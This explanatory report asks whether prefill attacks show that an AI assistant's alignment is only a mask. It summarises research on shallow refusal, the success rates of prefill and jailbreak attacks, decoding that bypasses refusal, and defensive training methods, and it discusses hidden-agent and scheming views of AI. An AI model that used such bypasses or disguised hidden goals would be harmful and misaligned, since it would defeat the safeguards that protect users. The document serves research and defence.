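# Whether prefill vulnerability shows that a language model's alignment is only a mask

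## What a prefill is and the argument drawn from it

A prefill is text that someone other than the model places at the start of an AI assistant's reply, and that the model then continues as though it had written the words itself. Software developers use prefills for routine purposes, but researchers and attackers have found that many models will carry out a harmful request they would otherwise refuse if the prefill supplies the start of a compliant answer. Some observers conclude that the well-behaved assistant is only a mask, a role the model plays in some contexts and drops in others. Others object that the test fabricates the model's compliance and then holds the model responsible for it.

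### How a model comes to write a reply

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, it computes the probability of every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the reply is finished. The model reads its reply so far as part of that text and keeps no separate record of which words it wrote.

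A base model, the product of the first phase of training, has learned only this kind of prediction and makes a poor assistant. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model may follow a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because questions often come in lists. Researchers worked around this by laying the text out as a script, with a line for a user and then an open line for an "assistant", so that the most likely continuation is an answer. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early version that put fourteen sample conversations before the real one so that the model could pick up what sort of assistant the script contained.

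Post-training makes that arrangement permanent. Developers run the model on many such dialogues and adjust its parameters until the assistant gives helpful, accurate replies and declines harmful requests. OpenAI first trained InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, on chats that people had written. It then hired 40 contractors to rank competing replies and trained the model towards the ones they ranked higher.

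The model still works by extending a text. When Marks and his co-authors at the AI company Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats with no conversation format around it, the model produced lines of file metadata instead of a poem, as if the request were part of a programmer's notes. But the assistant's behavior is not fully separate from this text prediction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a list of weapon-making instructions every time, even with no assistant anywhere in the text.

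In ordinary use, special markers divide a conversation into user and assistant turns, and the model writes whatever comes after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. That turn normally starts empty, but a prefill supplies its opening words. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for developers, gives an example in which a user asks Claude for its favourite colour. The developer's prefill says that Claude has no favourite but would pick green if it had to, and ends on the word "because", so that Claude continues with the reason. The guide recommends the technique for forcing output into a data format and for keeping Claude in character during role-play.

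A company that serves its model over the internet can disable prefilling. Anthropic does not support it on Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, both launched in June 2026, and a request that contains a prefill returns an error (Anthropic, 2026). The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot disable it, because whoever runs the model controls all of its input.

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered the same way across seven paraphrases, so when Claude Opus 4.5 chooses indie games over blockbuster games, the choice doesn't depend on the wording. They then started the model's answer with about 25 words praising blockbusters, cut off mid-sentence. In the example they print, the model continues the praise for a few lines, then says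 that it would itself lean towards indie games because they take more creative risks.

When the researchers planted the forged text in the model's reasoning instead of its answer, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the planted view in 48.6% of cases and went along with it in the rest. Few people would conclude from the cases where it went along that the model had no leaning towards indie games, because the seven paraphrases had just shown that it did. Much of the dispute is over whether to be equally lenient when the subject is nerve gas.

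Wang and colleagues chose trivial preferences because, when a model breaks off a harmful prefill, its behavior doesn't show whether it noticed the forgery or only refused harmful content as it would anywhere else.

### The mask argument

Put a dangerous request in place of the games and the argument goes like this:

1. Asked directly, the model refuses.
2. Someone supplies a short compliant opening, and the model complies.
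3. So the refusal is shallow: it depends on how the reply happens to begin.
4. So the values that the refusal seemed to express are absent.
5. So the assistant is a role that context summons, and its values do not belong to the model.

The first two lines are well-supported observations. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, the largest study of the subject so far, covered more than 20 strategies and found prefills consistently effective against every major current open-weight model. The third line also has good support. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe a similar idea, shallow safety alignment, in which safety training changes mainly the first few tokens of a reply.

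The disputed step is the one from shallow refusal to absent values, and it is easy to take without noticing. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025), a technical paper on steering models while they write, summarizes the finding of Qi and colleagues by saying that a model with shallow refusal "only pretends to be safe for the first few tokens". But Qi and colleagues measured how far training had shifted the model's word probabilities at each position in the reply, which is not evidence of an agent that pretends.

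The same paper inadvertently provides a good reason for caution. Its method uses a second model's scores to steer the output towards safer text during generation. With this method, a small Llama model with one billion parameters never complied with a harmful prefill in the tests, however many tokens the researchers supplied. If resisting prefills showed that a model had sincere values, adding this external correction would have given the small model sincere values, which seems wrong. And if resistance can come from something other than values, it is more plausible that a lack of resistance can too.

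*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends the disputed step more carefully. It concerns jailbreaks in general (inputs that get a model past its safety training), not prefills in particular. It considers only flagrant requests, where the model evidently recognizes that helping is bad, no trainer ever rewarded such help, and companies have a strong incentive to stop it. Simple tricks still get the model to comply. The post concludes that the model never learned the simple rule against helping people do serious harm, and instead learned narrower cues that produce refusals on the kinds of input used in training.

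Commenters on the post raised two objections. The first was that someone can be fooled without being bad, as when a person destroys a planet believing it is a simulation. The reply was that many jailbreaks convey no false belief, and that we do call a person unethical if they let themselves be talked into a murder they know is wrong. The second objection was that some jailbreaks leave the assistant's values alone and bring out a different character, so that the assistant "remains" aligned but is no longer the one answering.

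Prefills fit awkwardly into this exchange. If a prefill misleads the model at all, it does so about what the model itself has just been doing. It need not misinform the model about the user or the world, so the deceived soldier's excuse does not apply in its usual form. It also does not persuade the model to do anything.

There is also direct evidence that a weak refusal can coexist with sturdier moral comprehension. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) traces this comprehension to pretraining and finds that it survives post-training largely intact. The paper describes refusal as a thin control added afterwards, which in several model families responds to only one small signal of harm. A shallow refusal therefore does not establish that there is nothing moral underneath, and the mask view needs a separate argument for that step. Its defenders can reply that the model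 still complies once its refusal is bypassed, and that it could understand morality without being committed to it, as a competent swindler understands fairness. The finding does not show that what lies underneath the refusal amounts to values.

### Four conclusions and two kinds of mask

People who find prefill results alarming are often alarmed by different things. At least four conclusions are in circulation:

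- Refusal is shallow. This is a claim about one behaviour and where in the reply training installed it.
- The assistant character's values are weak. This concerns the speaker whose traits the replies express, and it means that the speaker gives way too easily.
- The underlying model has no values. Here the subject is the network that produces the speaker, and the claim is that it will continue a saint or a poisoner with equal indifference.
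- The underlying model has other, hidden values. On this view the network wants something, and the pleasant assistant is a means of getting it.

Someone can accept that refusal is shallow and reject every claim below it on the list. Someone can also hold that the assistant has firm values while the network has none. Marks and colleagues take roughly this view of where values belong. Under their persona selection model, post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a base model can simulate. They think it is reasonable to speak of that character's beliefs and goals, even if it is risky to speak of the network's. If they are right, the last line of the mask argument is less damning than it sounds, because the assistant could be a role and still have real values, which would belong to the character rather than the network.

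A commenter on the post about jailbreaks made the same point more sharply, saying that it is a category error to ask whether a language model is aligned, like asking whether the human race is left-handed. The post's author replied that what matters in practice is whether the whole system is safe. Both can be right. A model's instructions can harm someone even if the character who gave them was not the usual one. But whether the whole system is safe is a different question from whether the usual character has values, and a successful prefill is far more direct evidence about the first than about the second.

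The word "mask" covers two contradictory claims, that the model has no values and that it has hidden ones. In the first sense, the mask is a role with nobody behind it. Marks and colleagues call this the operating system view, in which the network is like a neutral simulation engine and all the goals belong to the simulated person. In the second sense, the mask is a disguise. The popular image is the masked shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction wearing a smiling face, which stands for a network that playacts the assistant to further its own aims. Marks and colleagues are unsure where current systems fall between these two views, and they sketch several intermediate possibilities.

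The difference affects what one ought to do. According to another LessWrong essay, *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, training the role well may be most of the job if nobody is behind it, but if a hidden agent is playing the role, the same training may only improve the performance. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, uses the word more loosely, for political leanings that survive beneath a model's neutral answers, without implying either that nobody is behind the role or that a hidden agent is scheming.

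Prefill vulnerability supports the empty-role sense of "mask" much more than the disguise sense. A network that merely extends text in the likeliest way would be expected to continue a harmful opening. But a hidden agent that acts harmless for its own purposes would have a reason to keep up the act even when someone else has written a harmful opening for it.

Even a confession produced by a prefill is poor evidence that a model has a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a fragment implying that it had a secret goal, and the model went on to describe a secret wish to make paperclips. This is a standard goal for runaway AIs in fiction, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training would have instilled it. More likely, the network continued the fragment the way such stories usually go. In this report, "mask view"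 means the claim that the assistant is a character called up by context and that its values do not belong to the model.

### The unfair-test reply, and what would count as a value

Opponents of the mask view argue that a prefill forges the assistant turn, which is the model's only record of its own conduct in a conversation. The forged text makes it look as if the model has already started helping, so the model is no longer deciding whether to help. It writes what whoever wrote that text would most likely write next. The test therefore shows how the model continues after a decision it never made, but not what it would have decided.

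Two facts about training strengthen the reply. In the first part of post-training, models learn to imitate answers that people wrote, and as Qi and colleagues point out, people do not naturally write an answer that begins by helping with a crime and then breaks off to refuse. In the later, reward-based part, the model learns from its own replies, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening from which it could learn to recover. A prefill therefore puts the model in a situation it has had almost no practice handling. People can also go along with a forged past, and in some experiments they have defended choices they never made.

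Still, a forged beginning does not determine what the model writes next. Someone who comes to his senses halfway through a terrible act can stop, and he owes that to the victim just as much if someone else started it. Qi and colleagues use the term "deep safety alignment" for the ability to recover from a harmful start. The reply that prefilling is an unfair test explains why a model with decent values might fail to recover. That makes failure weaker evidence that a model lacks decent values, but it gives no reason to think the model has them.

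This argument depends on what it takes to have a value. On a workable definition, having a value means having a lasting disposition to act, judge and correct oneself in line with it. An honest person mostly tells the truth, sees lying as a fault in herself and others, and corrects her own lies when she notices them. Because the definition does not mention consciousness, an outside observer can test whether it is met. It also allows for degrees, and it can apply to either the assistant character or the network. That flexibility is useful because people often switch between the two. A prefill test mainly measures self-correction, and only within a single reply whose opening is falsely presented as the model's own. It does not test the model's judgement.

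Each side may contest the definition. A defender of the mask view can say that it is too easy to meet, because an actor who played the part for long enough would meet it even if the value were not their own. They can also insist that a "lasting" value must last through a hostile change of context, in which case supplying a few words is exactly the right test. A critic of prefill tests can say that the definition is too demanding, because self-correction requires an accurate view of what one has done, and no one expects a person to regret the right things if they are relying on a falsified diary.

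*are we aligning the model or just its mask* raises a worry, separate from both sides' arguments, about models trained to reason through written safety policies before they answer. Such a model may hold the values in those policies, or it may only have learned to look up the relevant rule and apply it. Its written reasoning could look identical in either case. The essay suggests that the difference would show in situations the policies never covered, where values could still guide the model but it would have no rule to look up.

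## Why a few supplied words can undo a refusal

According to the third line of the mask argument, a refusal depends on how the reply begins. Researchers can explain fairly well why this is true of many models, and an invented example shows the main idea.

Suppose a harmful reply needs a compliant opening followed by a harmful continuation. Its probability is the probability of the opening times the probability of the continuation given that opening. If a base model opens compliantly with probability 0.6 and then continues harmfully with probability 0.95, it gives a harmful reply 57% of the time. Suppose safety training cuts the first probability to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.95. Harmful replies then fall to about one in a thousand, and anyone who tests the model by asking it for harmful things will conclude that it is very safe. A prefill supplies the compliant opening, so the first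 probability becomes 1 and the probability of a harmful reply rises to 95%.

Qi and colleagues describe the extreme version, in which training makes the first token of a harmful reply impossible but leaves the rest certain to follow if someone else supplies that token. Shallow alignment mostly lowers the first number in the example, while deep alignment also lowers the second.

### Where safety training changes a model

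Qi and colleagues tested how close real models come to this by comparing two assistant models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, with their base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Meta and Google released these small open-weight models in 2023 and early 2024. They are old now, so we can learn little about current systems from their exact figures.

The researchers took the 330 harmful instructions in a test set called HEx-PHI, which covers 11 kinds of misuse, and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then stepped through every answer one token at a time. At each position both models received the instruction and the harmful answer so far, and the researchers compared the probabilities that the two models gave for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

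KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) · log [ P(v) / Q(v) ]

Here P(v) is the probability the aligned model gives to token v, Q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and it grows as the aligned model gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. In the invented example, if we treat "compliant" and "not compliant" as the only two options, the divergence is about 0.91 at the opening and 0 after it.

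In both real pairs, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (2026), found a similar decline in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 by the twentieth token. Training therefore changed the later tokens too, though much less, so the invented example exaggerates the contrast.

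KL divergence measures how much two models differ, not whether the difference improves safety, so Qi and colleagues also tested behavior. They first tested how base models respond when their reply is started with a refusal. Without a supplied opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. Those rates dropped to 16.4% and 8.7% when the reply began with "I cannot", and to 2.1% and 1.0% when it began with "I apologize, but I cannot". Neither model had received any safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing rarely go on to comply.

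The assistant models rely heavily on such openings. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply to these instructions with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma model used a single phrase 96.7% of the time. So a developer could get most of the measured safety by teaching a model to start with a few set words, since its existing knowledge of language would let it complete the refusal.

The base-model result is also a problem for the mask argument. If harmful text after a harmful prefill shows that a model lacks good values, then safe text after a refusal prefill ought to show that a base model has them, and hardly anyone would accept that. A defender of the mask view can answer that both results show context deciding the output, as the view predicts. But a defender who says this gives up the idea that a prefill exposes what the model is really like, and is left only with the claim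 that text steers the model in either direction.

When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer to Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases. The rate rose to 51.5% with ten tokens, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the effect comes from the first few tokens, as one would expect if refusal depends mainly on how the response begins. Yet the rate levels off well below the invented 95%, and even with 40 tokens supplied, the model avoided harmful output in more than four cases out of ten. Finding out how much of this is due to safety training requires a separate comparison with the base model, given the same openings.

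The strongest evidence about where in a response the safety behavior is concentrated comes from experiments that retrained the model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat (trained it a little further) on 100 harmful examples. Six update steps raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most. They then repeated a similar attack with a training rule that held the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values and let those of later tokens change much more freely. The harmful rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Constraining the first five tokens therefore preserved most of the safety behavior, at least against requests without a prefill.

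Open-weight models generally have this weakness. However, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) note in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that in the largest survey, the larger reasoning models showed some resistance to generic prefills but little to tailored ones.

### Why training stops at the opening

Neither the human-written answers nor the reward-based practice described earlier gives a model much chance to learn to recover from a bad start. In reward-based practice, if a compliant opening has the invented probability of 0.001, ten thousand replies to harmful requests would include about ten such openings. The other 9,990 replies are rewarded for refusing at once, which doesn't teach the model what to do after it has started to comply. Practice so rarely includes a compliant opening that the 0.95 stays where it is.

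Bach and colleagues propose that the way training updates a model is a further cause. Each update follows a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the parameter change that would make the desired text more likely. They argue that early tokens receive stronger gradients, partly because less context separates them from the request and partly because every later prediction depends on them. A late token contributes only to its own prediction. The training signal for safety therefore weakens over the course of the reply, leaving the later positions incompletely aligned.

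This is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The paper defines a measure of gradient size at each position, but its graphs show divergence and token counts. Fading gradients cannot be the whole explanation, because models learn to finish long essays and proofs from ordinary text. Late tokens can evidently receive enough signal when the training data contain something to learn there. The shortage of examples that go wrong and then recover seems to me the more basic cause, and fading gradients may make the problem worse.

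Bach and colleagues also looked at which tokens the base model still rated higher than the aligned model did. The commonest were an end-of-text marker, brackets, line breaks and quotation marks, and dangerous words were not prominent among them. Part of what the divergence curves pick up must then be style. (For this analysis the researchers set a Llama 3 assistant against a Llama 3.1 base model, so some of the gap may also reflect the change of version.)

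They then tried an intervention that required no retraining. At each step of the reply, they lowered the score of every token that the base model preferred more than the post-trained model did, in proportion to the difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of four-token prefills fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Eight of nine scores on other tests moved by 1.2 points or less, and the ninth, on a test of toxic language, dropped by 4.7. The intervention only exaggerates a difference that post-training had already made, which suggests that post-training had shifted the model's predictions for later tokens in a safer direction, but not far enough to change what it wrote.

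### Attempts to deepen refusal

If training examples lack recoveries, the obvious remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then turns into a refusal. The examples read incoherently because the refusal interrupts a list of instructions mid-step. During training, the harmful part was absent half the time and otherwise ran from one to 100 tokens. They also mixed in harmless requests with the model's own earlier answers, to keep its behavior elsewhere from changing.

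The retrained Llama 2 model resisted prefills far better, and its scores on general tests barely changed. It also did better against attacks that use no prefill. For example, when attackers sampled many replies at unusual settings, their success rate on HEx-PHI fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make the model comply with harmful requests.

Later work found that recovery training can make models answer fewer harmless questions and can leave them vulnerable to jailbreaks that don't use prefills. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested recovery-trained versions of five models on 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous. Llama 3 8B answered 98% of them before the training and 26% after it. Gemma 2 2B went from 98% to 40%. Gemma 2 9B still answered all of them, but its average failure rate across six jailbreaks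 without prefills fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that recovery training leaves a different gap. The most likely next tokens after a harmful prefill are then those of a refusal, but harmful continuations remain lower in the model's ranking. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can skip the refusal and choose those lower-ranked tokens. The proposed fix is to train the model to attend less to the harmful prefill when predicting the next token. Across three open-weight models, this improved the average score on StrongREJECT, a measure of how much harmful help a reply gives, by a factor of up to 4.7.

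This is a serious security finding, but it is weaker evidence about a model's values than an ordinary prefill is, because the attacker repeatedly overrides the model's preferred word. That method could extract harmful text from any model that knows how to write it, whatever its values.

Bach and colleagues turned their token penalty into a training method, using 330 harmful requests and answers. Gautam and colleagues tried consistency training, which teaches a model to behave the same way with and without a misleading addition to its input. They record the probabilities the model gives for the first token of its reply when there is no prefill, then train it to give those same probabilities at every position along a harmful prefill. They measure how much a prefill increases compliance. A model that complied with every request would score zero on that measure, so they add a small training term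 that rewards refusals.

Coalson and Hong started from a different diagnosis, that in many models, removing one pattern of internal activity is enough to disable refusal. They call such a system fail-open, like a lock that releases when the power goes out. Their method finds the pattern that refusal currently depends on, blocks it, and trains the model to refuse anyway. It repeats this cycle up to ten times, keeping all the earlier patterns blocked, and uses no prefills in training.

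| Method | Source | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 5 supplied tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Recovery examples | Qi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, 40 supplied tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Token-penalty training | Bach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Token-penalty training | Bach and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
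| Token-penalty training | Bach and colleagues | Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |
| Consistency training | Gautam and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, added compliance | 52% | 0% |
| Consistency training | Gautam and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, added compliance | 36% | 0% |
| Fail-closed alignment | Coalson and Hong | Average of five models, 5 to 25 supplied tokens | 49.6% | 21.7% |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the prefills and judges differ. Bach and colleagues measured a starting rate of 23.0% on the same Llama 2 model for which Qi and colleagues report 42% to 57%. The two zeros also come from only 50 test cases per model.

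The fail-closed average combines very different results. After retraining, three of the five models failed at most 5.5% of the time, while Llama 3 8B still failed 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. Yet jailbreaks without prefills succeeded against the retrained Llama model only 0.5% of the time on average, the lowest rate of the five. A model that is very hard to trick into starting a harmful answer can still complete most of the ones started for it.

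### Missing route or patched reflex

Training on a few hundred answers that break off can sometimes turn a model that usually continues harmful prefills into one that rarely does. People who think the assistant's values are real can argue that the model already had them but couldn't act on them once its answer had started badly. The 256 examples probably taught the model that it can stop partway through an answer, rather than what is wrong with building a bomb.

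Several results fit this answer. Consistency training mainly teaches a model to behave with a prefill as it already does without one. Training that never involved prefills can also help. When Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B only to resist sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken suggestion, the compliance added by prefills fell from 52% to 34% on another test set. They also point out that a model reads from left to right, so its internal activity over the user's request is the same whether or not a prefill follows. A prefill therefore cannot erase anything the model worked out while reading the request.

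Bach and colleagues give a more direct example, based on Qwen 3 8B's replies to 384 harmful requests with prefills. Before the extra training, 145 replies contained explicit reasoning about safety, but 136 of those were still harmful, and the reasoning usually came after the harmful content. After the training, 231 replies contained such reasoning, and 196 of those were safe. The model could already raise the right considerations before the training, but they made almost no difference to the result.

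The opposing answer is that training only patched the model's refusal reflex. Recovery examples teach the model to give a stock refusal at a new place in the reply. Consistency training does this almost literally, because it copies the first-token probabilities, which in these models mostly favor starting a refusal, to every position along the prefill. Llama 3 8B also stopped answering some harmless questions, as one would expect if training had strengthened its response to alarming words rather than improved its grasp of harm.

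Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* that models often reject harmful requests without understanding why they are harmful. In their experiment, switching off the neurons most important for reasoning badly damaged the model's reasoning but left its safety behavior largely intact. This is good evidence that a model can refuse without reasoning, but weaker evidence that nothing else in the model bears on harm. People also pull back from cruelty without reasoning about it, and we do not usually count that against their values.

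I think the patched-reflex answer better describes recovery training, while the missing-route answer better explains why prefill resistance sometimes improves without any training on prefills. We could distinguish them by testing whether a retrained model also abandons kinds of harmful answers that its training didn't cover, while still answering harmless questions that sound similar. Results so far are mixed, even within a single method.

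Either answer weakens the inference from shallow refusal to absent values. If the values were already there, failing the test did not show that they were missing. If training installed only a reflex, then a model can pass the test without values, as it also can when its output is steered from outside. A defender of the mask view can still object that a disposition which 256 examples can add and six update steps can remove is too easily changed to count as a value. But fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas a prefill changes only its input, so the fact that fine-tuning can remove a disposition is weak evidence about whether the model has it now.

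### What outsiders can still test

All of these experiments used open-weight models, and outsiders can no longer repeat them in the usual form on Anthropic's newer models. According to *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current developer guide, prefilling the final assistant turn is unsupported starting with the Claude 4.6 models and Claude Mythos Preview. The *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date the change to February 5, 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out. Before that, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* already listed the technique as unavailable with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

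According to the current guide, newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of prefilling unnecessary. The guide lists steering around needless refusals as one of the old uses, and it does not present the change as a safety measure. Models from before the 4.6 generation still accept prefills, but they are being retired. Anthropic scheduled Claude Sonnet 4.5 for retirement on November 30, 2026, and warned developers in October that prefills that worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 can return an error on its successor, Haiku 5.5.

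Blocking prefills stops an attack without changing the model, and an error message is no evidence of how the model would have continued. Anthropic's staff can presumably still find out, since Marks and his co-authors gave Claude Opus 4.6 text with no conversation format. Everyone else has to extrapolate from older Claude models or other companies' open-weight models, which is risky given the wide spread in the table. Nobody outside the company can cite an ordinary prefill test as evidence that the current Claude models' refusals are shallow, or that they no longer are.

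Anthropic still allows outsiders to place a forged assistant message earlier in the conversation. This is a different test from a prefill, which stops mid-sentence and leaves the model to continue. Here the model gets a finished reply and a new user message, so it has a natural point at which to disown what came before. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, however, a request returns an error if it rewrites an earlier message and then sends back the model's genuine reasoning from a later turn.

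## How supplied text changes which speaker the model continues

Whether recovery training gives the model a way back to refusal that it lacked or only patches a reflex, both explanations assume that the same assistant is speaking before and after the prefill. On the mask view, the speaker can change, because the network continues whichever speaker best fits the text so far, and a compliant opening is strong evidence that the speaker complies. If a harmful answer follows, the network is, on this view, still applying its usual rule to different evidence.

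The view is appealing because a single rule explains the polite assistant, the pirate in a role-play and the harmful reply after a prefill, and that rule doesn't involve values.

### How the mask view developed

Marks and colleagues do not claim that their persona selection model is original. They credit earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus in 2022, Murray Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, and the blogger nostalgebraist in 2025.

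janus was trying to describe models with no assistant training, such as OpenAI's GPT-3. These models write characters who plan and want things, but they write those characters' enemies just as readily and drop them all when the scene changes. janus therefore called the network a simulator and compared it to the laws of physics, with the characters as objects that move under those laws. If a student fails an exam, nobody blames physics for not having studied.

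In January 2023 Scott Alexander applied the idea to ChatGPT on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in one of the plainest statements of the mask view. He had previously thought that training turned the simulator into something else, such as a truthful oracle or an agent whose goal was to be helpful. In the post he instead concludes that "GPT can only simulate", and that punishing it for simulating bad characters only makes it simulate a good one. On this view, when ChatGPT correctly describes itself as a machine learning model, the speaker is a fictional character who happens to resemble the real system.

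Shanahan and colleagues held that a model plays a weighted combination of all the characters consistent with the text so far, as summarized in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024). On this view, a prefill only has to change the characters' weights, rather than replace one character with another.

nostalgebraist's contribution concerned how thin the assistant's part was. When developers first asked models to play a helpful AI, the training text contained no record of any such being, and a short list of virtues left most of the character open. Later models filled the gaps partly from what people had written about earlier chatbots. This helps the mask view, since a sketchy character should be easier to displace than a detailed one. It also suggests a remedy, which is to write a fuller character, and that would be a strange thing to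 recommend if the character's traits made no difference.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To predict the rest of the story well, a network has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Pretraining on enormous amounts of such text enables it to simulate real people, fictional characters and fictional AIs.

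Post-training then acts as evidence about one character, the assistant. Each training example shifts the model's predictions toward an assistant with the traits of someone who would give that reply to that request. This would explain why models that researchers trained to slip security flaws into code later expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to programming. Someone who sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious, so the training made a malicious assistant more probable. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the wider change did not appear, even though the code was much the same.

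Researchers have also found some evidence of this inside models. In GPT-4o, the internal feature that most strongly controls the effect also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Another study found an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the speaker resembles an AI assistant. The axis already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations can move a model away from the assistant end of the axis, so the speaker can change even when no one has written part of the model's reply for it.

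When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then reversed itself. According to a footnote to a discussion of such inconsistency, models in other cases go to great lengths to stay consistent. A compliant prefill exploits this tendency, because helping is then the only consistent way to continue. Many jailbreaks work on the same principle, according to the footnote.

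Marks and colleagues also discuss near-gibberish strings that attackers find by automated search and select for making a compliant opening likely. They doubt that such a string works by giving the network evidence of a more compliant assistant. They compare its effect to getting a novelist drunk, who then still writes the same character, but badly. Once the reply has opened compliantly, that opening is evidence that the assistant is complying, and the network continues the reply accordingly. On this account the assistant is still the speaker, so the attack's success is not enough to support the mask view.

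They leave open whether the assistant's traits explain everything an AI assistant does. Besides the disguised agent and the neutral simulator, they consider several possibilities. A *router* is a simple mechanism that picks which character to play. One trained to keep users engaged, for instance, might switch characters whenever a user seemed bored, even if none of the characters cared about engagement. An *actor* is another human-like character who plays the assistant, faithfully or not. On the *narrative* view, the network simulates a whole story, and the plot may change the assistant in ways the assistant would not choose, as when a decent person in a novel slowly becomes corrupt.

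The right-hand column below applies each view to prefills, which Marks and colleagues do not do.

| View | Where goals come from | What a harmful continuation would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden agent | The network itself, with the assistant as a disguise | Little, since a careful agent would keep up the disguise |
| Router | Partly from the mechanism that selects characters | The opening triggered a change of character |
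| Neutral simulator | The simulated characters only | The opening made a complying speaker likelier |
| Actor | A second character who plays the assistant | The actor followed the script as it now stood |
| Narrative | Partly from the direction of the story | The story reached a point where the assistant goes wrong |

Four of the five views fit easily with a successful prefill, so the result does little to help us choose among them. Marks and colleagues also think their own evidence does not settle how complete their model is. Post-trained models continue ordinary text much as base models do, which counts against a strong hidden agent. But some of the assistant's preferences also show up outside its turn, which counts against a purely neutral simulator. Post-training also creates some new internal features, although in one study they made up less than 1% of the total.

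Marks and colleagues also do not assume that the answer will stay the same. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman chess and Go players from networks that had never seen a human game, so goal-directed behavior can arise without being copied from a character. Much heavier post-training might produce such behavior in language models too. Developers expanded post-training substantially during 2025. Marks and colleagues did not find their model a worse guide by the end of the year, but they think it could become one.

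### A prefill as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the mask view's central inference a precise form. Suppose a dangerous request has just arrived and the network is, in effect, weighing two possible speakers, one who complies with it and one who refuses. The rule says how a piece of text should change the odds:

P(complier | opening) = P(opening | complier) · P(complier) / [ P(opening | complier) · P(complier) + P(opening | refuser) · P(refuser) ]

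Some invented numbers show its force. Post-training has made a complying speaker unlikely, with a prior probability of 0.01. A complier would begin with the supplied opening half the time, and a refuser only once in 10,000 times. Then:

P(complier | opening) = (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.99) = 0.005 / 0.005099 ≈ 0.98

One short phrase has raised the probability of the complying speaker from 1% to 98%. A phrase can have this effect if one speaker would write it and the other almost never would, even if it contains no argument. A compliant opening is nearly ideal for this. The better safety training has taught the assistant to avoid such openings, the stronger the evidence for the complying speaker when somebody supplies one.

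Enough weak evidence can have the same effect. Suppose each example in a series favors the complier by only two to one. Starting from 1%, three examples raise the probability to 7%, five to 24%, seven to 56% and ten to 91%. The curve is S-shaped, rising slowly, then steeply, then flattening out.

Real models can follow such a curve closely, as Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, showed. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, having first shown it up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant's answers already matched a chosen personality. Three of the five main personalities were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, and the other two were forms of nihilism. The researchers also strengthened or weakened each personality directly by adding a pattern to the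 model's internal activity, a technique called steering. They described the results with one equation:

log odds of the personality = b + γ·N^(1−α) + a·m

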